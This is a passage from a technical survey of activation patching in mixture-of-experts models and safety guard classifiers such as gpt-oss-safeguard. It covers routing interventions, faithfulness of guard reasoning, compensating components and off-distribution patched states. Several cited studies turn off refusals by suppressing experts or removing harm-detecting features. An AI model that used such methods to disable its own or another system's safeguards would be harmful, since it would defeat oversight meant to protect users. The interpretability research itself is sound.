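|---|---|---|
| whole layer output | −2.25 | −2.09 |
| A's weighted contribution | −2.10 | −1.90 |
| router weights alone | −0.06 | −0.44 |
| A's output, weights held fixed | −2.10 | −2.10 |

When expert A's weight is the same in both runs, patching A's contribution gives the same result as patching its output. When the weights differ, the difference between the two results shows how much A's weight matters. A's contribution is its weight times its output, so, as with attention weights and values, the effects of patching each separately need not add up to the effect of patching both.

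*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) edits router scores to change only which experts are chosen, while keeping each expert's input the same. It also swaps in random or matched experts as controls. Other router edits change more than the choice of experts. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tests a method that forces an expert to run by raising its score to the highest of any expert on that token. In a model that selects four experts by the formula above, this gives the forced expert at least a quarter of the total weight, even if it would normally get less.

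Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguished the experts a model favours on a type of task from those that influence its output. They identified the first group, which they called domain experts, by how often and how confidently the router selects them. To find the second group, the "driver" experts, they perturbed the router scores and measured how far the output distribution moved. In Mixtral and two other general models, tested on sentiment analysis, general knowledge and mathematics, the two groups overlapped but were not the same.

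They then multiplied the experts' scores by 0.8 to lower their weights. On sentiment analysis, this reduced DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy from 0.608 to 0.556 for domain experts and to 0.515 for drivers. Mixtral's accuracy fell slightly more for domain experts (from 0.514 to 0.431) than for drivers (to 0.441). Multiplying a negative score by 0.8 raises it, so adding or subtracting a constant would be a cleaner intervention. Both experiments also change only the routing, so they would miss much of the effect of an expert like A, whose output changes while its weight stays the same.

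### When only one run uses the expert

If the router does not select an expert, the expert contributes exactly zero to the layer's output. Zero is therefore a more natural replacement for an expert than for an attention head, which always writes something. The difficulty is what to do with the other experts. The researcher can remove expert B from the bomb run in three reasonable ways:

| After removing B | Direct effect on m |
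|---|---|
| leave A's weight at 0.7 | −0.09 |
| rescale A's weight to 1 | +0.51 |
| let C take B's place at weight 0.3 | −0.06 |

The second result has the opposite sign because it includes the effect of giving A more weight. A study that removes experts has to specify which of these it did.

To measure one expert's contribution, it is best to leave the other experts' weights unchanged. When patching from the harmful run into the benign one, the researcher adds B's contribution to the cake run, where it was zero. The weights of A, B and C then add up to 1.3, a total the router could never produce. A second test can check whether this matters by replacing C with B and recomputing the weights. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) makes this kind of swap, replacing a selected expert with an unselected one and applying the model's own normalization rule.

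To patch only an expert's output, the researcher needs that expert's output on the source prompt. If the expert did not run on that prompt, the researcher can compute the output by feeding the expert x from the source run.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, compared patching a whole layer with patching single experts. They used two general models and factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and measured the logit of the true answer ("Virginia") minus that of a false one ("Milan"). They first added noise to the subject of the sentence. To patch a whole layer, they restored its clean output at the last token. To patch a single expert, they added the difference between its clean and noised contributions, without re-routing or rescaling. They chose the layer and the expert using 128 prompts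 and tested them on another 128.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts selected per token | 8 of 128 | 2 of 8 |
| Layer and expert tested | layer 44, expert 69 | layer 19, expert 6 |
| Gain from restoring the whole layer output | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Gain from restoring the expert's contribution | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Expert's gain minus that of other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

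In Qwen3, about half of the layer's effect came from a single expert, expert 69. Other active experts are a good control because they also contributed to the layer's output on the same prompt. A patch taken from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so expert 69 seems to carry information about the particular fact. But the size of the edit explains part of its advantage over other experts. Its advantage over the active expert with the closest router weight fell from 0.46 to 0.19 when Lu and colleagues scaled both patches to the same length.

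In Mixtral, the clean run selected expert 6 on 83 of the 128 test prompts, yet restoring it helped less than restoring the other active expert. Restoring both selected experts helped more than restoring random pairs. A strong effect from patching a whole layer may therefore come from the combination of experts rather than any single one. The study corrupted its prompts with noise, so it would be worth repeating with matched prompts.

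### Whether later routers select different experts

A patch in layer 20 changes the input to every later router, which may then select different experts. By default, this re-routing is part of the patch's total effect on m. To measure its contribution, the researcher can repeat the patch with the later routers' selections fixed to those of the base run. If the patch lowers m by 2.1 with free routing and by 1.5 with fixed routing, 0.6 of the 2.1 drop depends on re-routing.

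*RouterInterp* (2026) defines an expert's routing margin as its score minus the kth highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert if this margin is positive, so the margin helps predict when re-routing will happen. In a model that selects four experts, suppose an expert has a score of 1.20 and the fourth-highest of the other scores is 1.15. A patch that lowers the expert's score by 0.06 replaces it with a different expert at nearly the same weight. The layer's output can jump when the experts switch, and a gradient taken in the base run would not predict that jump.

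A researcher can also make an edit without changing a router's scores by adding a vector u with Ru = 0, since R(x + u) = Rx. *RARE* removes the part of a steering vector that would change the scores. In gpt-oss-120b, the router's input has 2,880 dimensions and the router scores 128 experts, so at least 2,752 dimensions remain for such an edit. Routers in later layers still need checking, because the layers in between can turn u into something that affects their scores.

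### Selection counts and gradients in Mixtral

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, used 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts to compare two ways of ranking the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct. This is a chat model, and the outcome of interest was refusal rather than a guard's label. One ranking used each expert's share of the selections in its layer. The other used the average absolute gradient of the sequence loss with respect to the expert's row of router weights.

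| | Selection counts | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Experts needed for 80% of the total score, benign / harmful | 151 / 154 | 52 / 58 |
| Top-10 experts that benign and harmful prompts share | 3 | 8 |
| Where scores are most concentrated | layers 8–15 | final layers |
| Experts classed as shared / benign-dominant / harmful-dominant | 216 / 22 / 18 | 245 / 6 / 5 |

The two rankings would lead a researcher to patch different experts. The counts suggest that the model relies on somewhat different experts for benign and harmful prompts in the middle layers, whereas the gradients suggest that it relies on much the same experts for both in the layers near the end. With only 10 prompts per group, some experts probably crossed the classification thresholds by chance.

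Neither score measures an expert's effect on refusal. The sequence loss measures how well the model predicts text, so a router weight can have a large gradient without affecting whether the model refuses. There is a further problem in any model that selects two experts. Their weights depend only on the difference between their two scores, so at each token the gradients for the two scores are equal and opposite. In the bomb run of the invented layer, the derivative of m is

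0.7 × 0.3 × (2 − 0.3) = 0.357

for expert A's score and −0.357 for B's. Their absolute gradients are therefore identical, although A contributes 1.4 to the margin and B contributes 0.09. Averaging over tokens can separate the experts, since they have different partners at different tokens, but the score still doesn't measure what each one contributes.

For each ranking, Siddiky also suppressed the five most benign-dominant experts while the model answered 100 harmful prompts, and counted the responses that did not meaningfully help.

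| | Experts from counts | Experts from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or unhelpful, before and after | 24, 14 | 34, 22 |
| Changed from refusing to helping | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from helping to refusing | 8 | 3 |

A sign test on the prompts that changed gives p = 0.08 for the count-based experts and p = 0.008 for the gradient-based ones, so there is reasonable evidence of an effect only for the gradient-based experts. The unpatched model gave 24 such responses in one experiment and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the effect of suppressing the count-based experts. It is also unclear why experts that the router favours on benign prompts should support refusals of harmful ones. General disruption of the model could explain the effect. The study did not suppress random experts for comparison, and a control using random active experts from the same layers would help to test this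 explanation.

### Causal control in a small model with geometric routing

Ordinary experts are hard to interpret because each is a large network that can do many things. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, studied small language models (76 to 84 million parameters) with 1,024 much simpler experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in the residual stream. The router places each token in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose learned positions have the highest cosine similarity to it.

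Because each expert writes along a single direction, applying the unembedding to that direction shows which words it promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", for example. About 15% of the experts had a single clear topic. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested these labels with four interventions:

- **Knockout.** They set an expert's weights to zero. On "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", this lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.
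- **Steering.** They moved the token's position towards an expert's position in the routing space. Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts.
- **Suppression.** They prevented the router from selecting an expert. This lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% and of place names by 23.2%, each on relevant prompts.
- **Rewriting.** They replaced the direction along which the place-name expert writes. The probability of place names fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change on the control prompts.

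Steering and suppression act on the routing, while rewriting changes an expert's output without changing the router. Together, the three methods give good evidence that some experts in this model do what their labels suggest. Suppressing random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because the model uses only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for any one token, so a random expert was probably not running. Random active experts, as in Lu and colleagues' study, would be a stricter comparison.

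These results may not apply to guards. Steering towards experts for military and legal words raised the probability of those words by only about 20%, and Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest that safety-relevant content may be spread over more experts. They found similar steering effects with an ordinary linear router, so the method does not depend on geometric routing. However, full-sized experts with many internal directions may not have such clear functions.

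### The experts in gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI fine-tuned the gpt-oss-safeguard guards from its general gpt-oss models. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* and the guard's model card.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active per token) | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | 117 billion (5.1 billion) |
| Layers | 24 | 36 |
| Experts per layer | 32 | 128 |
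| Experts selected per token | 4 | 4 |
| Experts in total | 768 | 4,608 |

Testing every expert takes fewer patches than there are experts. An expert that runs on neither prompt contributes zero in both runs, so patching its contribution gives a recovery of exactly 0. At any position, at most eight experts per layer run on at least one of the two prompts, so each patching direction needs at most 192 expert patches per position in the smaller guard and 288 in the larger one.

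No published study appears to patch individual experts in gpt-oss-safeguard or any other dedicated guard. The related work on gpt-oss-20b concerns refusals rather than labels.

A first study should probably put one policy in each prompt. When OpenAI supplied several policies at once, the larger guard classified the text correctly under all of them only 46.3% of the time, and the smaller one 43.6%. With several policies in a prompt, the label for one could also change because the guard confused it with another.

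### Holding the reasoning fixed or letting it change

The guard writes its reasoning between the prompt and the label, so a patch to the prompt's states can affect the label in two ways. Later positions can use the patched states directly, or the patch can change the reasoning text, which then affects the label.

To measure the direct effect, the researcher appends the reasoning from the unpatched run to the prompt, applies the patch, and reads m just before the label. The wording of the reasoning is fixed, but the states at those words can still change because they depend on the patched prompt. To measure the total effect, the researcher applies the patch and lets the guard write new reasoning before it gives a label. In a third run, the researcher gives this new reasoning to the unpatched guard to isolate the effect of the text.

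Suppose a patch to the bomb prompt gives these margins:

| Patch applied | Reasoning text | m |
|---|---|---|
| no | original | +5.0 |
| yes | original | +4.4 |
| no | written under the patch | −2.0 |
| yes | written under the patch | −3.0 |

The patch has a total effect of −8.0, but only −0.6 when the reasoning is fixed. The new text alone accounts for −7.0, and the remaining −0.4 comes from the patch and the text acting together. The patched component largely determines the verdict by changing what the guard writes, so a researcher who always kept the text fixed would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

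Whether the reasoning is regenerated or fixed also affects recovery. With regenerated reasoning, the denominator is the gap between the two prompts when each has its own reasoning. With fixed reasoning, both prompts need the same text, and if that text ends with "this violates the policy", the guard may label both as unsafe. The gap is then close to zero, which makes recovery hard to interpret. Cutting the reasoning off before its conclusion would help, though the guard might behave differently after incomplete text.

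Two studies of other reasoning guards suggest that the written reasoning often has little influence on the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) sampled a guard's reasoning five times and found that 2.5% of verdicts on text inputs changed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) applied a probe at several points in a guard's reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. The paper concludes that the verdict is fixed before the guard writes its reasoning.

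Neither result establishes this causally. Samples of reasoning about the same prompt usually argue for the same verdict, so resampling cannot show what would happen if the text argued for the opposite one. The probe only reads the model's activations without changing them. The resampling figure is still a useful baseline, because a patch with regenerated reasoning has to change clearly more verdicts than resampling alone.

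A stronger test replaces the reasoning with text that argues for the other verdict. *RFEval* (2026) uses such counterfactual reasoning to test general reasoning models. It counts the reasoning as having causal influence if the stance of either the later reasoning or the answer changes. For a guard, measuring the change in m would be better, because the guard could write a different argument and still return the same label.

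The results may also differ for gpt-oss-safeguard because of how OpenAI trained it. The guard in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* learned from reasoning that supported the correct label, which encourages its reasoning and label to agree. OpenAI did not directly optimize the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard, and warns that it can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy. A sentence in the reasoning that cites a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule affected the label.

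### Repeating the patch at every token

A patch to the prompt's states still affects the written reasoning, because later tokens can attend to the patched positions. But it does not control what an expert does at those later tokens. The router selects experts again at each one, and an expert patched only in the prompt may run unpatched hundreds of times before the guard produces its label.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by repeating the patch for every generated token. They gave the same prompt to two versions of a chat model, one with safety training and one without. At each step they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the activations of selected neurons into the other model, and added that model's next token to the text. Patching about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered over 90%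 of the effect of safety training on the safety of the responses. Patching the same number of random neurons had no effect. The models had about 7 billion parameters and were not mixture-of-experts models.

For an expert in a guard and a pair of prompts, the procedure would be:

1. Run the guard on the source prompt plus the reasoning so far, and store the expert's weighted contribution at the last position.
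2. Run the guard on the base prompt plus the same reasoning, and paste that contribution in at the last position.
3. Add the next token from the patched run to the reasoning.
4. Repeat until the guard reaches the label, and read m just before it.

If the router selects the expert at a token in only one run, the expert contributes zero in the other. The last positions of the two runs always correspond because both runs end with the same text. For the first generated token, the last position is in the prompt's template.

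This version has a weakness that Chen and colleagues' does not. If the base prompt is about a bomb and the source prompt is about a cake, the source run soon has to process reasoning about a bomb, and its activations may reflect the mismatch rather than a benign request. A researcher could avoid this by patching between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the same prompt, which would test what the guard's fine-tuning changed. That comparison relies on each expert having a similar role in both models. To keep these roles similar, Chen and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that only rescales neurons. It is unclear whether OpenAI's fine-tuning preserved the roles to the same extent.

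Repeated interventions can also prevent the model from finishing. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) raised the router scores of a group of experts in a reasoning model while it solved problems. The model's accuracy fell from 0.381 to 0, and 98% of runs reached the length limit. In a guard, a run cut off this way would have no label and no readout position, so leaving it out of the average could hide the patch's main effect. A study of this kind should report both the average change in m and how many patched runs produced a label.

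## Necessity, sufficiency and components that compensate

Patching one component can close the whole verdict gap in one direction and have no effect in the other. This can happen when two of a guard's components each detect harm, and the direction that works depends on how the guard combines them.

### Either head, or both

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 on the bomb prompt and 0 on the cake prompt. In the first invented guard, either head can trigger the verdict, so the margin m is +3 if at least one of them writes 1 and −3 otherwise.

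| Run | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake prompt | 0 | 0 | safe |
| cake prompt, A from the bomb run | 1 | 0 | unsafe |
| bomb prompt | 1 | 1 | unsafe |
| bomb prompt, A from the cake run | 0 | 1 | unsafe |

In the second guard, m is +3 only if both heads write 1.

| Run | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake prompt | 0 | 0 | safe |
| cake prompt, A from the bomb run | 1 | 0 | safe |
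| bomb prompt | 1 | 1 | unsafe |
| bomb prompt, A from the cake run | 0 | 1 | safe |

In the first guard, the harmful-into-benign patch gives a recovery of 1 and the benign-into-harmful patch gives 0. In the second guard, the results are reversed.

Both patches leave one head on and the other off. Each guard gives the same verdict in these two mixed states, so one patch changes its verdict and the other doesn't. A researcher who only pasted benign states into harmful runs would wrongly conclude that neither head matters in the first guard, and one who only pasted harmful states into benign runs would make the same mistake about the second.

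### What each direction supports

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two directions as tests of sufficiency and necessity. If the researcher wants to explain the unsafe verdict, a harmful-into-benign patch tests whether a state is sufficient to produce it, and a benign-into-harmful patch tests whether the state is necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. The roles swap for the safe verdict, which in the first guard requires both heads to be off.

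Claims of sufficiency and necessity are both relative to the rest of the base run. A positive harmful-into-benign result supports the claim that head A's state from the bomb run was enough to make this guard's verdict unsafe when everything else was as in the cake run. A positive benign-into-harmful result supports the claim that the unsafe verdict depended on head A's state when everything else was as in the bomb run. It doesn't show that the guard needs head A to flag other harmful prompts.

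The result of patching a head can depend on which benign prompt is paired with the harmful one. Suppose a guard flags a prompt only if head W detects the word "kill" and head I detects harmful intent. If the pair is "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I paint a fence?", patching head I's output from the first run into the second has no effect, because head W is still off. If the benign prompt is "How can I kill a process?", head W is already on, and the same patch flips the verdict. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ in few ways for a first search, partly because this makes the sufficiency test more sensitive. They say the sufficiency test typically has low sensitivity, while the necessity test typically has high sensitivity.

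A sufficient component may also be only the last step of a longer computation. They give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". When the base run contains random words instead, restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, because that output already reflects everything before it. Restoring only the head's output does nothing, since the second word is still wrong. The necessity test finds the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words.

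### Using both directions to sort components

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the two arrangements OR gates and AND gates, and adds a third, the ADDER, in which the effects add up. With m = 3a + 3b − 3, patching either head alone moves m to 0, so the recovery is 0.5 in both directions.

They propose searching in both directions and comparing the results. If the unsafe verdict is the behaviour of interest, components found only with benign-into-harmful patches belong to AND gates, those found only with harmful-into-benign patches belong to OR gates, and those found with both belong to ADDERs. This method requires comparable thresholds in the two directions. A researcher who required a recovery of 0.4 for benign-into-harmful patches and 0.6 for harmful-into-benign patches would mistake the two additive heads for an AND gate. The team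 uses a misalignment score to check for this problem.

Most automated searches for the components behind a behaviour use only the necessity test, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. A greedy search, which removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output hardly changes, still finds one branch. After it removes head A from the first guard, head B becomes necessary, so the search keeps head B and classes head A as irrelevant. If it had tested head B first, it would have kept head A instead. Gradient estimates miss both branches, because a small change to either head has no effect while the other is fully on.

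Chen, Yang and colleagues found that OR gates in the language models they studied typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the task required. They did not study guard models.

### Backup heads

A backup component is harder to find than the second branch of an OR gate because it may do nothing in an unpatched run. Suppose either head A or head B can trigger "unsafe" by writing 1, but B writes 1 only when the prompt is harmful and A has not already written 1.

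| Run | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake prompt | 0 | 0 | safe |
| bomb prompt | 1 | 0 | unsafe |
| bomb prompt, A from the cake run | 0 | 1 | unsafe |
| bomb prompt, A and B from the cake run | 0 | 0 | safe |

Patching head B alone has no effect in either direction, because its stored output is 0 in both runs. Routine inspection of the unpatched runs would not reveal head B's role either. The researcher can detect it only by patching head A and looking at what changes, or by patching both heads together.

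Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found heads like this in GPT-2 small. On the sentences about John and Mary, they identified 26 heads that are mostly responsible for predicting the right name. Three of them, the name movers, copy the name to the output. The team disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. When they disabled the name movers, several heads that don't normally copy the name started to do so.

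Compensation can also come from heads that suppress the answer less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that when the three name movers were removed from the same model, two heads that normally suppress the right name accounted for 39% of the compensation. These heads suppress words that earlier components have promoted, so they suppress the name less when the name movers are off.

### How much later components compensate

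In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a general language model with 32 layers. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how later layers' direct contributions to the model's top answer changed. In one example, a later attention layer contributed substantially more after they replaced layer 18's output. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss.

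The paper also reports that layer 23's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the output it restored. On average, the output was never fully restored.

Compensation on this scale would hide most of a component's direct effect on a guard's verdict. Suppose a head directly supplies 2.8 points of a 7-point gap in m. Patching it would give a recovery of 0.40 if nothing else changed, but if later components restore 70% of the loss, m falls by only 0.84 and the recovery is 0.12.

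Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and tested several model families on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the remaining 0.3. In tests on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, later components partly compensated for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head that had been supporting the right word even raised that word's logit.

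The components that compensated also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons in the last layer that compensated most on each token. No neuron made the list on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher who finds a component that compensates on one pair of prompts therefore can't assume that it does so on others.

#### Compensation from normalization

Some compensation does not involve a backup. Removing a head usually makes the final state shorter, and since the normalization step divides by a factor S proportional to the state's length, everything else in the state then counts for more. If the factor changes from S to S′,

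change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

For a logit of 15, a direct loss of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization offsets more than half the loss. The margin m is less affected because it is usually much smaller than the logits themselves. If m is 4 and the head adds 0.5 to it, the same ratio gives a change of 0.08 − 0.51 = −0.43.

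Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure. They measured single logits, so the share for a guard's margin is probably smaller. Holding S fixed during the patch removes this source of compensation. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero replacement, which changes the length of the state the most.

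#### Why backups exist

Wang, Variengien and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers work by improving the current guess at the next token. An early head would perform an unfinished task and mark it as done. Removing that head would leave the task unmarked, so a later head with the same ability would perform it. In support of this, GPT-2's backup heads started copying names when they received the input that normally goes to the name movers. But some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

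*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in refusals. It searched chat models for sparse-autoencoder features (learned directions in the activations) whose suppression stops a refusal, and found redundant features that stayed dormant until earlier ones were suppressed. The study of ten vision-language models described earlier repeated its search to account for such redundancy. None of these studies measured compensation in a dedicated guard.

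### Patching several components together

A recovery of 0 does not clear a component. Nothing may depend on it, but another component may also be doing the same job, a backup may have taken over, or the component may need a partner that is off in the base run. Patching components jointly can help to tell these cases apart. For two heads, a useful measure is

interaction = effect of patching both − effect of A alone − effect of B alone.

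The interaction is the effect of patching both components together minus the effects of patching each one alone. For benign-into-harmful patches, with each effect measured as the drop in m, it is 6 − 0 − 0 = 6 in the first guard, 6 − 6 − 6 = −6 in the second, and 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 for two additive heads. In the backup example, it is also 6.

Testing every pair takes a lot of compute. Llama Guard's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially. Fixing one strong head at its benign value and repeating the sweep over the other 1,023 takes much less. If a single backup compensates for the fixed head, patching that backup will now have a large effect. If there are several backups, the researcher may need to fix each one found and repeat the sweep, or patch groups.

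Testing random groups of heads can reveal redundancy without first identifying a head that has a strong effect. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted inputs, is designed to disable 4, 6 or all 8 of a layer's heads together. It replaces each chosen head's attention with equal weights on the current and all earlier tokens, so the head still produces an output but no longer attends to some of those tokens more than others. A guard study could instead patch in the group's outputs from a benign run and compare the effect with that of patching control groups of the same size.

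### Thirty-five components that together suppress a word

A cause can also be spread over so many components that each one seems unimportant. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama-2-7b-chat to complete a factual statement while forbidding it from using a particular word. Forbidding the right answer instead of a wrong one lowered the right answer's odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. This result concerns a chat model following an instruction, not a guard's label or a refusal.

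The team divided the final state at the last token into 1,057 contributions, one from each of 1,024 heads, 32 feed-forward blocks and the initial embedding. They took each contribution from a run that forbade the right answer, pasted it into a run that forbade a wrong one, and measured the change in the right answer's log-odds. They then ranked the components and patched the top one, then the top two, and so on. The top 35 (28 heads and 7 feed-forward blocks) suppressed the right answer as strongly as all 1,057. The 13B and 70B versions of the model needed 36 and 34 components, although those models have more components in total.

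The strongest head multiplied the right answer's odds by only 0.43, which is about 12% of the full effect on a log scale. A head ranked about eleventh accounted for 2%. A researcher who patched components one at a time and ignored any recovery below 0.2 would have found no cause.

The other 1,022 components may still matter. Their contributions roughly cancel out, which is why 35 components can match the effect of all 1,057. Some of the 1,022 oppose the suppression, and the total effect drops sharply when the team adds the lowest-ranked ones.

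These patches also measured only direct contributions, because the team held every other component's output fixed. This prevents compensation but doesn't show which earlier components determine the 35 components' outputs. The experiment tests sufficiency. To test necessity, a researcher would remove the 35 components' contributions from the run that forbids the right answer and let later components respond.

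*Forbidden Facts* also reports a case where restoring a single head flips the answer, although that head is only part of the cause. The model completed "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" with "California" 96.3% of the time when the forbidden word was "floor". Adding "from California" to the assistant's description lowered this to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. Restoring the strongest suppressing head raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. This made it the top answer again, which would count as a complete success when measured by flip rate, but it closed only a quarter of the probability gap.

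### Harm-detecting features in gpt-oss-20b

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) summarizes a conference paper that tested necessity and sufficiency in gpt-oss-20b, the general model that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is based on. The study is about whether the model refuses, not what label a guard assigns.

Probes separated harmful from benign content with 91% accuracy by layer 7 of 24, but the refusal decision did not consolidate until around layer 20. Pushing the model's state along a single direction could suppress or induce refusals, most effectively at about layers 12 to 17.

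The researchers also trained transcoders, which break a model's computation into more interpretable features, and found features that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these features eliminated refusals, but injecting them into benign prompts had no effect, even at high strength. COAI Research concludes that the features are necessary for refusal but not sufficient.

This pattern fits an AND gate, in which the features work only together with another component that benign prompts don't activate. Another possibility is that later layers erase the injected signal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports something like this in Sarvam-30B, a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. Adding a direction for harmfulness at layer 10 affected the refusal tokens in the logit lens at first, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it at several layers did not help. To look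 for a missing component in gpt-oss-20b, one could inject the features together with other states from a harmful run and search for the smallest group that produces a refusal.

A control that removes the same number of other active features would strengthen the claim of necessity, but COAI Research does not mention one in its summary.

Other studies also suggest that detecting harm and refusing are partly separate processes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports this for chat models, although it finds that the two are generally correlated. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in gpt-oss-120b. The refusal direction separated the examples best, but its causal effect was brittle. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly.

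A guard's job is much closer to detecting harm than to refusing. OpenAI's fine-tuning may have connected the harm-detecting features more directly to the label. If so, injecting them could be sufficient in gpt-oss-safeguard-20b even though it is not in gpt-oss-20b. A researcher could test this by first checking that fine-tuning has not changed what the features respond to, then injecting them into the guard on benign prompts, letting it write new reasoning and measuring m.

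## Artificial internal states and misleading subspace patches

Pasting an activation into another run can create an internal state that a guard never reaches on a real prompt. Suppose a researcher replaces the state at "bomb" after layer 20 of the bomb prompt's run with the corresponding state from the cake run. Later positions have already had 20 layers to take in information about the bomb, but the patched position now represents a cake. There may be no prompt that produces this combination. If the margin m changes, the change may come from a mechanism the guard normally uses or from one that is active only in this mixed state.

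A mixed run can change the output more than the source prompt does. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives an example from Pythia-410M, a general language model, using pairs of movie reviews that differ in one adjective and one verb. Patching both words after layer 14 or 15 moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the whole review. This happened in only one of the seven models tested.

Patching every position in a layer at once avoids the problem because it reproduces the source run exactly, but it can't show which position matters.

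### Patched states outside the natural range

Patching only part of a state can produce an unusual state even at a single position. Suppose a guard's states for harmful prompts fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some pair of states will cause this for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

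They also compared language models' natural states with states altered by three methods: adding the average difference between two groups, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and patching trained subspaces. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

A difference between a patched state and the states the guard normally produces is often harmless. If the next computation multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds an unusual vector n with Wn = 0, then W(h + n) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Whether a difference matters also depends on the claim being tested. A patch that pushes a harm feature to an unusual value could still show that the guard responds to the feature's sign, but it would be poor evidence of how the guard responds to ordinary variation in the feature's size.

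A more serious problem occurs when the patch activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units that assigns class A whenever the total is positive. They then add the average difference between A and B to each state from class B.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
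| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches change the class to A, but the first one works through unit 3, which no real input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would count the first patch as evidence about how the network recognizes class A.

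The new pathway may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first patched state produces class A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75, and a third class, C, when it is above. Without a patch, that number must exceed 1.25 to produce class C. In a guard, the context could be the policy, so a patch that works as expected under one policy might produce strange verdicts under another. Repeating an important patch under several policies and prompt templates can help detect such effects.

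Matching the size of a control edit doesn't solve this problem, because a small edit can also activate a silent pathway.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of real states from the intended class. In the small network, this turns unit 3 off and the class no longer changes. Grant and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that the original effect was artificial. However, the nearest mixture is the average of the two class-A states, and the network's total for that average is 0, so it doesn't count as class A either. The correction also cancels the second patch, even though that patch worked through unit 1, which real inputs do use. An average of real states can be unrealistic, and mean replacement carries the same risk.

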